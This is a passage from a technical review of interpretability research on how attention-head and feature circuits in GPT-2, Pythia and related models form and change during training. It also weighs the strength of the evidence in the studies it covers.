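A **copy-suppression head** lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again, but the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The paper studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained.

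In Pythia, copy-suppression heads help with IOI. Both names are already strong candidates when these heads run, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often in the prompt, which is the wrong answer. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have already promoted the right name, so head 10.7 lowers the right name's logit and hurts performance.

Tigges and colleagues scored every head in a circuit on tests for these roles, then added up the scores at each checkpoint and rescaled the totals to find out when each type of head appeared. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and greater-than performance rose immediately afterwards. Successor heads appeared at around the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance, and copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period but at varying speeds.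 Model size made little difference to this timing, which could explain why larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them, and all Pythia models were trained on the same data.

The match in timing is fairly coarse, because checkpoints in this period are 2.1 billion tokens apart and only three or four cover the range from 2 to 8 billion. The induction result is the best supported, because Olsson and colleagues (2022) had already seen these heads form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in other models. But Barez and colleagues point out that this kind of timing does not show that the heads' formation caused the new ability. Testing that requires intervening on the formation itself, which Olsson and colleagues tried by changing the attention computation so that an induction circuit could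 form within a single layer.

It is also unclear what the role tests measure early in training, because a head's attention pattern can appear before or after the head becomes useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that at 1 billion tokens, Pythia-1B already had heads that attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did no harm. In OLMo 1B, a model from another family, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token clearly reduced accuracy at 2 billion tokens, although they hardly attended to it yet.

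### Heads that lose their role

Once a model had learned a task, its performance stayed roughly level, but the heads responsible for it changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that role towards the end of training as head 11.0 took it on. Tigges and colleagues don't know what coordinates such exchanges. They suggest that the model may compensate for a weakening head the way it does for an ablated one.

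A researcher who learned from an early checkpoint that head 4.6 copies names would thus be wrong about the later model, though another head might copy names instead. To check, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-2 small, to work out how Pythia solves IOI at the end of training. They found largely the same three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and raising the logit of the right name. The main difference is that copy-suppression heads help in the last step in Pythia.

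They then measured how much of each step the known types of head accounted for at other checkpoints:

score of a step = total effect of the heads with the expected role / total effect of all heads at that step

Both totals ignore the sign of each effect. Suppose that in the last step the name movers have a combined effect of 2.0 on the logit difference, the copy-suppression heads 1.5 and all other heads 1.0. The score is then 3.5 / 4.5, or 78%. If one name mover stops copying and another head takes over with the same effect, the score does not change.

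Tigges and colleagues calculated these scores for models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using every checkpoint of the smallest model and about a third of those of the others. After the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly level, even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The larger models had similarly high scores, with small differences in the heads involved. For example, Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

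### Is it the same algorithm?

The stability of the scores is informative because they could have fallen. If a model had switched to heads with no recognised role, those heads would have added to the denominator but not the numerator. The stability also matters because IOI can be solved without the three steps above. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a model with one layer and two attention heads that solves a fixed-template version of the task perfectly, though that model learned nothing else.

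Still, a steady score is weaker evidence than the phrase "the same algorithm" suggests. A head counts as a name mover if it passes Wang and colleagues' copying test in more than 10% of cases, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small passed it in over 95%. The head's whole effect then counts towards the score, including anything it does besides copying. The test for the first step is looser still, since a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, followed by a manual check of its attention.

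A score just above 50% also means that heads without a recognised role account for nearly half of the effect. Those heads could change completely between two checkpoints, and the score would stay about level if their total effect did. The measurements begin only once every type of head in the final circuit has appeared, so they would not reveal an earlier, different way of solving the task.

The study computes the three scores only for IOI. For greater-than, it tracks the types of head over time but not the steps that connect them. For gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement, it compares only lists of circuit components. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, in Pythia, the types of head that solve IOI at the end of training also account for most of the measured effect at earlier checkpoints, once all those types have appeared.

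### Overlap and size

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits' nodes using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. They compared each checkpoint's circuit with earlier ones and smoothed the results by averaging neighbouring values. Circuits in larger models generally had higher similarity and fewer sudden changes. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training on all four tasks, but the gendered-pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

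Jaccard similarity is hard to interpret here because the pruning rule lets the circuit's size vary. If a circuit grows from 60 nodes to 100 and keeps all the original ones, the similarity is only 0.6, although no nodes have been replaced. Smoothing makes real changes look smaller, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 between two checkpoints appears as a fall to 0.7. Low similarity also doesn't imply a different function, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits in Pythia with the same function.

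Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit nodes was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. But Pythia has only six models in this size range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant. Larger models also have more nodes to choose from. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384, so a circuit could contain more heads in the larger model and still be a smaller share of the model's heads.

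### Repeated training and other models

Tigges and colleagues name two main limitations of their study. The tasks are simple enough for small models to do, and harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. All the models also come from one family, with the same architecture and training set-up. Later studies are relevant to both limitations.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten versions had a median accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 91.7% at the end. The heads kept changing after that, and none of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 at first carried information about whether the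 subject was singular or plural to the verb's position, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important.

The neurons that process the subject were more stable. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 most important ones at step 18,000 were still in the corresponding set at the end. During training, these neurons gradually switched from sending their signal through head 15.7 to using head 13.7. This fits the picture of heads changing while the task stays the same, and extends it to a task whose steps Tigges and colleagues had not traced. A new finding was that the circuit tended to shrink as training went on. By the end, 18 neurons and head 13.7 were enough to control most of the behaviour in Pythia-1B. When Yao, Boguraev and colleagues replaced the activations of these components with those from a sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, or the reverse, the model's preference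 moved 83% of the way to the other verb.

Individual heads are even less likely to match across training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each from different seeds, then matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads' attention patterns was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were consistently the least stable.

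The strongest challenge comes from other model families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads in three models by their attention patterns and removed each group in turn. Besides Pythia-1B, the models were OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which routes each token through a few of its 64 "expert" subnetworks. The table shows the change in IOI accuracy, in percentage points:

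| Model | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Heads that attend to the right name | Heads that attend to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. Accuracy doesn't capture every effect, since removing the last group in OLMoE lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 without changing which word ranked first. But the table gives little reason to expect an account of IOI in Pythia to hold for other model families.

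In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name slightly improved accuracy, which seems to count against Tigges and colleagues' account. But when Xu removed both these heads and those that attend to the wrong (repeated) name, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the wrong name. Xu calls the second group S-inhibition heads, but it may include some copy-suppression heads, since a copy-suppression head in Pythia also attends to the wrong name. If so, the joint result fits the last step of the Pythia circuit, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads both contribute. One reason for caution about these experiments is that Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

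Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to test for a shared algorithm without first describing it. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its IOI circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then checked whether a model's internal representations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. Their score is 0 if the model's own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer no more often than chance. The score averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

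This agrees with the claim that Pythia models of different sizes solve IOI in the same way, which differs from GPT-2's. But it is not independent support, because Sun and Toneva took their Pythia circuits from Tigges and colleagues. Models with the same architecture and training data may also have similar representations for reasons unrelated to how they solve IOI.

Later evidence for a link between model size and circuit size is less clear. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to eliminate 80% of the logit difference on IOI. It took five in Pythia-160M, two in Pythia-1.4B and three in Pythia-6.9B. Both findings could be correct, because removing only some of the heads that contribute to a behaviour can be enough to break it. The Pythia models also had logit differences of only 0.29 to 0.55 on these prompts, so there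 was little behaviour to remove.

In three Qwen2.5 models, removing one head was enough. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data. In the two larger Qwen models, that head is in the first layer. Xu found that removing almost any few heads from the first layer can seriously damage other models, so this head may do general processing that IOI requires.

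Harder tasks have received less attention. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B and again found that some attention heads changed roles, while the MLP layers were more stable. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) questions whether a harder task has a single circuit even in a fully trained model. He scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. When he grouped the problems whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, he found about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, and in some cases swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 points. But the number of groups depends on the cut-off, and at 0.4 all 64 kinds of problem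 fell into one group.

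## Ou et al.: circuits while a model learns new facts

While Tigges and colleagues tracked general skills, Ou, Yao and colleagues followed the circuits of four models as the models learned new facts (*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, 2025). Four members of Ou and Yao's team had also worked on the knowledge circuits study.

### Invented biographies

The team invented short biographies to be sure that the facts were new. Each biography gives a person's birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. For example, Liora Shane Driscoll was born in 1935, lives in Newport News, specialises in agronomy, attended North Carolina State University and works at Google. Each fact appears in one of 50 sentence templates, and the order of the sentences varies.

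The corpus contains 133,408 biographies of 50,000 people, or about 10 million tokens. About four fifths of the people have invented names, so everything about them is new to the models. The others have the names of celebrities from Wikipedia but invented details, so the models' earlier training probably covered the person but not these facts. Each person has between 1 and 27 biographies, and most have only a few.

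Ou and colleagues trained four existing models on this text using standard next-token prediction. At checkpoints during training, they used EAP-IG to score the edges for three of the five relations (city, field of study and employer). The clean prompts had the form "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of", for 300 people of a given type. The corrupted prompts named someone else, and the metric was the logit difference between the two people's answers.

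### A fixed number of edges

At every checkpoint, the circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign. The number of edges depends only on the model:

| Model | Parameters | Epochs of training | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 25 | 32,491 | 8,000 | 24.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 | 231,877 | 20,000 | 8.6% |
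| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 10 | 742,996 | 50,000 | 6.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 7 | 886,597 | 50,000 | 5.6% |

Ou and colleagues chose these numbers so that the circuits would keep over 70% of the full model's performance. This is hard to check from their curves because the curves show Hit@10 for the circuits but accuracy for the full models.

These circuits may not be minimal, because the procedure never tests whether fewer edges would do. A quarter of GPT-2 small's edges is a lot for recalling a person's employer. Tigges and colleagues searched only among circuits with up to 5% of a model's edges, and all four circuits here are larger. The largest GPT-2 medium circuit in the earlier knowledge circuits study had about 0.7% of the model's edges, although that study counted edges more coarsely.

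### Related facts are learned faster

The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people. The circuits' Hit@10 was higher for celebrities throughout training. The full model's accuracy was also higher throughout, both at predicting the first token of a fact in a biography and at completing a prompt, so the difference is not an artefact of pruning.

Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn new facts more efficiently when the facts relate to something they already know. The experiment supports this, but the names may explain part of the difference between celebrities and invented people. The invented names combine first, middle and last names from shared lists, so many people have the same first name and the model has to tell them apart by the combination. A celebrity's name is probably more distinctive. Testing invented names that the model had often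 seen before, but with no facts attached, would help separate the two explanations.

The circuits also did better on facts about people who appeared more often. To test whether the choice of edges caused this, the team ran circuits found with frequent facts on rare ones, and vice versa. Both kinds of circuit performed about equally well on the same test set. The circuits therefore do worse on rare facts because the weights store those facts poorly, and choosing different edges would not help much.

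### Circuit entropy and the two phases

The second finding concerns how the circuit's importance is distributed over its edges. Ou and colleagues turn each edge's score S(e) into a share of the total and then calculate the entropy of those shares:

P(e) = |S(e)| / sum of |S| over all edges in the circuit

circuit entropy = − sum over all edges of P(e) · log P(e)

If a circuit has four edges with equal scores, each edge's share of the total score is 1/4 and the entropy, using base-2 logarithms, is 2. If the scores are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75. With scores of 13, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 1. Lower entropy means that the total score is concentrated in fewer edges. The entropy stays the same if every score is doubled or if two edges exchange scores.

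In all four models, the entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium, and epoch 1 in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. The circuits' Jaccard similarity to the final circuit rose throughout training, slowing at the same points. Ou and colleagues infer a **formation** phase, in which the model assembles the important nodes and edges, followed by an **optimisation** phase, in which the structure stays fairly stable while the computations within it improve.

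The different turning points are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models were also trained with different batch sizes. Going by the batch sizes the team lists, Phi-1.5 processed eight times as many batches per epoch as GPT-2 small. The turning points come after roughly 2,100, 2,400, 1,200 and 2,400 batches. The evidence for two phases is also weaker in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, because their formation phase ends at epoch 1. Their curves have almost no section before the bend, so they look much like the curve of any quantity that falls steeply and then levels off.

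### Running a model with another checkpoint's edges

If the phases are real, edges chosen after the turning point should work better than edges chosen before it. Ou and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small. They took the circuit's edges from the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end of training. They ran each of these four circuits with the weights from every checkpoint, so at any one checkpoint the circuits differ only in their edges.

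All four lists improved only after the formation phase, and the two later lists ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. If the earlier lists had a Hit@10 of 0.50, for instance, the later ones would have 0.77.

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it tests the edges by running the model. It shows that the choice of edges matters and that the later ones suit the trained model better. But it doesn't show that the change happened abruptly at epoch 7. The average combines the list from just before the turning point with the one from the start, when the model knew none of these facts and the scores measured little. A sharper test would compare only the two lists on either side of the turning point, then compare pairs of lists equally far apart at other times.

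The earlier lists also improved considerably once the optimisation phase began, so part of the learning takes place in the weights and does not depend on finding new edges.

### Do deeper layers change first?

The third finding is that circuits develop from deep layers to shallow ones. In the proposed account, middle and deep layers first learn to extract a fact from the representation of the person, and the lower layers then put more information into that representation. The evidence comes from three measurements, made mostly in the two GPT-2 models:

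- **Heads.** Mover heads, which draw information from the subject, increased from almost none during the formation phase, while relation heads became fewer. Both changes occurred mainly in middle and deep layers, and the proportions then levelled off.
- **Edges.** During the same phase, the circuit came to include more of the edges that start in middle and deep layers and fewer of those that start in lower layers.
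- **Intermediate predictions.** Read through the unembedding matrix, the middle and deep layers gave the right answer a low probability at first. In the second phase, it was often already prominent there before the final layer.

The first two measurements partly follow from the method. Since the number of edges is fixed, the circuit can't gain edges in deep layers without losing them elsewhere. The team classifies a head by comparing how much the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens contribute to the answer through it. Until a model has learned something about Liora Shane Driscoll, her name can contribute little to the answer, so few heads can count as mover heads.

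The second half of the account has less evidence. Performance rises while the circuit's structure is stable, and Ou and colleagues infer from this that lower layers improve later. They do not measure the lower layers' representations directly, and the edges in those layers change at the same time as the edges in deeper ones. One could test the order by copying only the lower layers' weights from a late checkpoint into the model at the turning point and measuring how much recall improves.

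### What else could produce these curves

The fixed edge count can hide a change in the circuit's real size. If recall in GPT-2 small came to depend on only 2,000 edges, the circuit would still contain 8,000, and the other 6,000 would be included because they happened to score slightly higher than the edges left out. Those 6,000 could enter or leave the circuit without any change in how the model recalls a fact.

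Noisy scores would make edges enter and leave the circuit even if the model had stopped changing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared exact patching effects in GPT-2 small with EAP's estimates. The exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and the estimates often varied by more than their average. When they resampled the prompts and repeated the search on unchanged models, the circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, that means 28% of each circuit's edges are missing from the other. Some of their circuits had only a few dozen edges or fewer, so the figure may not apply to circuits of 8,000 edges. Ou and colleagues would still need to repeat their search at one checkpoint with other prompts to see how much similarity to expect when the model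 hasn't changed.

A stronger signal can lower the measured entropy even when each edge's true share of the total score stays the same. Suppose the true scores of four edges are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 early in training and ten times as large later, while estimation error adds 1 to each score both times. The entropy of the true shares is 1.75 both times, but the measured entropy falls from 1.99 to 1.89 because the error is smaller relative to the differences between the edges.

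The timing in GPT-2 small is some evidence against this last explanation. Entropy fell fastest in the formation phase, when the four circuits with fixed edges did not improve, and more slowly once they began to improve. However, Hit@10 doesn't change when a right answer climbs from rank 3,000 to rank 50, so the signal could have been growing before the score rose.

Another problem with similarity to the final circuit is that it must reach 1 at the end. Even a circuit that lost a random tenth of its edges every epoch would grow more similar to its final version. But its similarity curve would steepen towards the end, whereas the measured curves flatten. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the circuit settles down, and the flattening is better evidence.

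As controls, Ou et al. compared circuits with the full model, exchanged circuits between frequent and rare facts, and trained GPT-2 small for ten more epochs on a second invented corpus. They report that more than 60% of the circuit's edges then changed, and that mixing in some of the old biographies reduced both this change and the forgetting. They report no comparison with random edges or with a circuit for an unrelated task. The second comparison matters because circuits are often unspecific. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to choose circuits of heads and MLP layers, and found that removing another task's circuit harmed a model about as much as removing the circuit for the task being tested. If an unrelated circuit in GPT-2 small also changed until epoch 7, the phases would reflect the model's general adaptation to the new text.

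### Later studies of new knowledge

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) already presents the two phases as an established result. Later experiments have produced more mixed results.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, taught GPT-2 large and three newer models facts about invented concepts. They made each circuit just large enough to keep 70% of the model's performance, so circuit size could change during training. The circuits became denser and more interconnected within about 1.5 epochs, then changed slowly and settled after epoch 5. This supports the pattern of a fast stage followed by a slow one, using a different pruning rule from Ou et al.'s.

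In GPT-2 large, the density of a concept's circuit had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how well the model learned the concept, while the density of random graphs, used as a baseline, had almost none. Denser circuits were also associated with more forgetting later. When the team used density to choose 1% of the old facts for review during further training, the model still got 22% of the old facts right, compared with 12% when they chose at random. Circuit structure evidently carries some useful information about learning, but a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

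Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found no stable second phase. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on updated Wikipedia articles and, like Ou and colleagues, kept the top 50,000 edges. The circuit's similarity to the original one dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling, but it would have levelled off if the circuit had settled. The model also kept gaining and losing facts. They derived their circuits from a single question, about the heads of state of 16 countries, so the result is weak evidence about factual recall in general. Still, it suggests that the two-phase pattern may depend on text as regular as the invented biographies.

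### Comparison with Tigges et al.

| | Tigges and colleagues | Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | from scratch, 300 billion tokens | existing models, 10 million tokens repeated 7 to 25 times |
| Behaviour | four general skills | recall of invented facts |
| Circuit size | varies, to keep 80% of performance | fixed for each model |
| What stays stable | types of head and their share of each step in IOI | most edges and the proportions of head types, after the turning point |
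| What keeps changing | individual heads and circuit size | performance, as the weights improve |

The two results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues measured the steps of the IOI algorithm only after all its parts had appeared, which corresponds to the phase after formation. They also warn that circuits from early checkpoints, when a model still does badly at the task, are generally not meaningful. That warning also applies to the start of the biography experiment, and the contrast between the two phases depends partly on those early circuits.

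Each design can detect changes that the other would miss. If one mover head replaced another with the same function, the edge similarity that Ou and colleagues measure would fall, and they might take this for a change of structure. The Pythia study's path patching would show that the model still performed the same step. Ou and colleagues' entropy measure is designed to show when a few edges come to dominate a circuit, which the Pythia study's scores would not reveal.

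The timescales also differ greatly. GPT-2 small trained on about 250 million tokens over all 25 epochs, while Pythia's regular checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so the whole biography experiment would fit between two of them. In Pythia, heads slowly exchanged roles over tens of billions of tokens. The biography experiment may have been too short to show this, so a circuit that looks settled at its end might still change with much longer training.

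## Dunefsky et al.: circuits of features traced through MLP layers

In the three studies so far, an MLP layer is a single node. Yao and colleagues could tell that MLP 17 of GPT-2 medium helps produce "French", but not which computations inside that layer were responsible. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a wider network to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. They then traced circuits through those units.

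### What patching leaves open

Suppose a researcher wants to know what activates a feature after an MLP layer. Patching on one prompt shows that the feature depends on an earlier feature for Polish surnames. But a feature for English surnames might also activate it, and the Polish-surname feature might not activate it on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result, but doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one prompt.

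Reading the layer's neurons one by one is difficult because many of them respond to unrelated things. The usual remedy is a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a long list:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)
reconstruction = W_dec · z + b_dec
loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards leaving most features at 0, and λ sets the balance between them. For the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might find one feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for sport.

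An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns the features before it into the features after it. A feature after the layer usually combines many neurons, and an earlier feature's effect on it depends on the state of those neurons, which changes with the input.

### Transcoders

A **transcoder** has the same two equations as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's *output*:

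loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z)

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, that is 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. Training on 60 million tokens took from half an hour for GPT-2 small to three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B.

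The connection between two features now follows from the additive residual stream. Let feature A be in an earlier layer than feature B. B's activation is ReLU(enc_B · x + b_B), where x is the normalised residual stream. If B is active, ReLU changes nothing, and apart from the constant b_B the activation is just enc_B · x. The stream is a sum of earlier outputs. One of them comes from A's layer, and the transcoder approximates it as another sum, in which A's term is its activation z_A times its decoder vector. A's share of B's activation is therefore

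contribution of A to B = z_A · (dec_A · enc_B)

Only the first factor, z_A, changes with the input, because the second, in brackets, depends only on the trained weights. If dec_A is (2, 0, 1) and enc_B is (0.5, 3, 1), the inner product is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A then contributes 6 to B on a prompt where z_A is 3, and 1 on a prompt where z_A is 0.5.

Dunefsky and colleagues treat layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations. The weights alone therefore give the sign and relative strength of a connection, but its exact size varies somewhat with the input. A strong positive connection doesn't guarantee that B will be active, because other features may push it below 0.

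### Attention heads and de-embeddings

A feature often affects a later word through an attention head. When a head at position t attends to position s, it multiplies the residual stream at s by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and weights the result by its attention. The contribution to feature B is then

contribution of position s = attention from t to s · ((W_OVᵀ · enc_B) · x_s)

The vector W_OVᵀ · enc_B works like an encoder vector placed before the head. Its inner product with any earlier feature's decoder vector gives the strength of the connection from that feature through the head to B. Earlier features also influence where the head attends, but Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights at their values from the original run, so they can trace what a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

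The same calculation shows which tokens activate a feature directly, by taking the inner product of the feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding. Dunefsky and colleagues call the resulting list of scores a **de-embedding**. It is the counterpart of direct logit attribution, which shows which tokens a component promotes in the output. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of surnames. De-embeddings are most informative in the first layer, where features tend to respond to single tokens. Researchers can interpret a deeper feature by de-embedding the first-layer features most strongly connected to it.

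### Keeping only the strongest paths

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one active feature and work backwards:

1. Run the model once on a prompt and store its activations.
2. Calculate how much each earlier feature, each earlier attention head and the token's own embedding contribute to the chosen feature.
3. Keep the N largest contributions.
4. Calculate what contributed to each of those in turn, which makes every path one step longer, and keep the N paths whose newest steps contribute most.
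5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then merge all the paths into one graph, counting any stretch they share only once.

The procedure prunes by attribution. It never replaces an activation and measures the effect on the output, as ACDC does for every edge. The greedy search sets no minimum for how much of the feature's activation the circuit must explain, so a small graph might account for most of it or only a little. The search also ranks contributions by signed value, so it drops features that strongly suppress the one under study.

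### Transcoder features compared with SAE features

A circuit of features is only useful if people can tell what the features stand for. To test whether they can, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, and shuffled them. A rater then saw the texts that most activated each feature, without being told which network the feature came from.

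| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be chance, so the result supports only the claim that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. The difference is larger within the first row, where 16 of the interpretable SAE features but only six of the transcoder features seemed to respond to a particular token whatever the context. That leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features with a more complex pattern, though this was an additional observation and not the main comparison.

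Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the accuracy of transcoders and SAEs. They replaced the output of one MLP layer with a transcoder's or an SAE's version and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 3.2 million tokens of web text. They repeated this with different values of λ in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. However, they chose the learning rate by testing it on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

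### Identifying a feature without reading the text

Knowing which texts activate a feature can lead a researcher to look only for a circuit that fits. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did nine blind case studies on random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small. They could use activations, circuits and de-embeddings, but could not look at the prompts until they had made a guess.

In one study, the strongest paths led to several positions in the hidden text. At the feature's own position, the de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. They were years such as 1973 one position earlier, surnames two positions earlier, and an opening parenthesis six positions earlier. Dunefsky et al. guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The circuit contained no feature for the comma before the year,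 although most of these citations had one. This omission turned out to be correct, because the feature's activation was 12.1 without the comma and 12.5 with it.

| Guess from the circuit | What the feature responds to | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| semicolons in academic citations | the same | success |
| the word "All" | the same | success |
| "said in an interview" and similar | the same | success |
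| "though" or "although" at the start of a clause | the same | success |
| mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | the same | success |
| past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | forms of "caught" | mostly a success |
| not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | the same, in any text | mostly a success |
| phrases like "with a total estimated" | a broader range of local contexts | failure |
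| "biology" as a subject of study | scientific subjects in general | failure |

This is fairly good evidence that the circuits contain information about the features. In seven of the nine studies, Dunefsky and colleagues also did not let themselves check which first-layer features were active, because those features reveal much of the text. But nine features are a small sample, some are very simple, and the researchers graded their own guesses.

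The "caught" feature also shows that transcoders can weaken a distinction the original model makes clearly. In that model, the feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball", so it responds to the participle. With transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. A circuit traced through these transcoders therefore can't fully explain how the model separates the two uses.

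### How MLP 10 handles the greater-than task

Dunefsky and colleagues next applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". An earlier manual study had found that MLP 10 is important for this task and had examined its neurons. The strongest paths confirmed the importance of MLP 10, running to it from first-layer features through attention head 9.1, which brings information about the starting year to the last position.

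The three features of MLP 10 whose activations varied most across the prompts each responded to starting years in a certain range, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. This suggests that a few features, each responsible for a range of years, together favour the years that are large enough. The weights alone also gave evidence of this task. Among the first-layer features most strongly connected to these MLP 10 features through head 9.1, the top de-embeddings included two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

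To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much their activations varied. They kept the top k, set the rest of MLP 10 to zero, and scored the model by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a few features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. Leaving it out removed the drop, but the transcoder still did not match the original layer.

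They suggest that the 24th feature does harm because it raises the logits of all years about equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because their score uses probabilities computed over only the year tokens, and adding the same amount to every year's logit leaves those probabilities unchanged. The feature may instead interfere through the last layer, or through the final normalisation, where a large extra vector would shrink the effect of the others. Either way, a feature's variance is a poor guide to whether it helps, and anyone who stopped at 23 features would have missed the problem.

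### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

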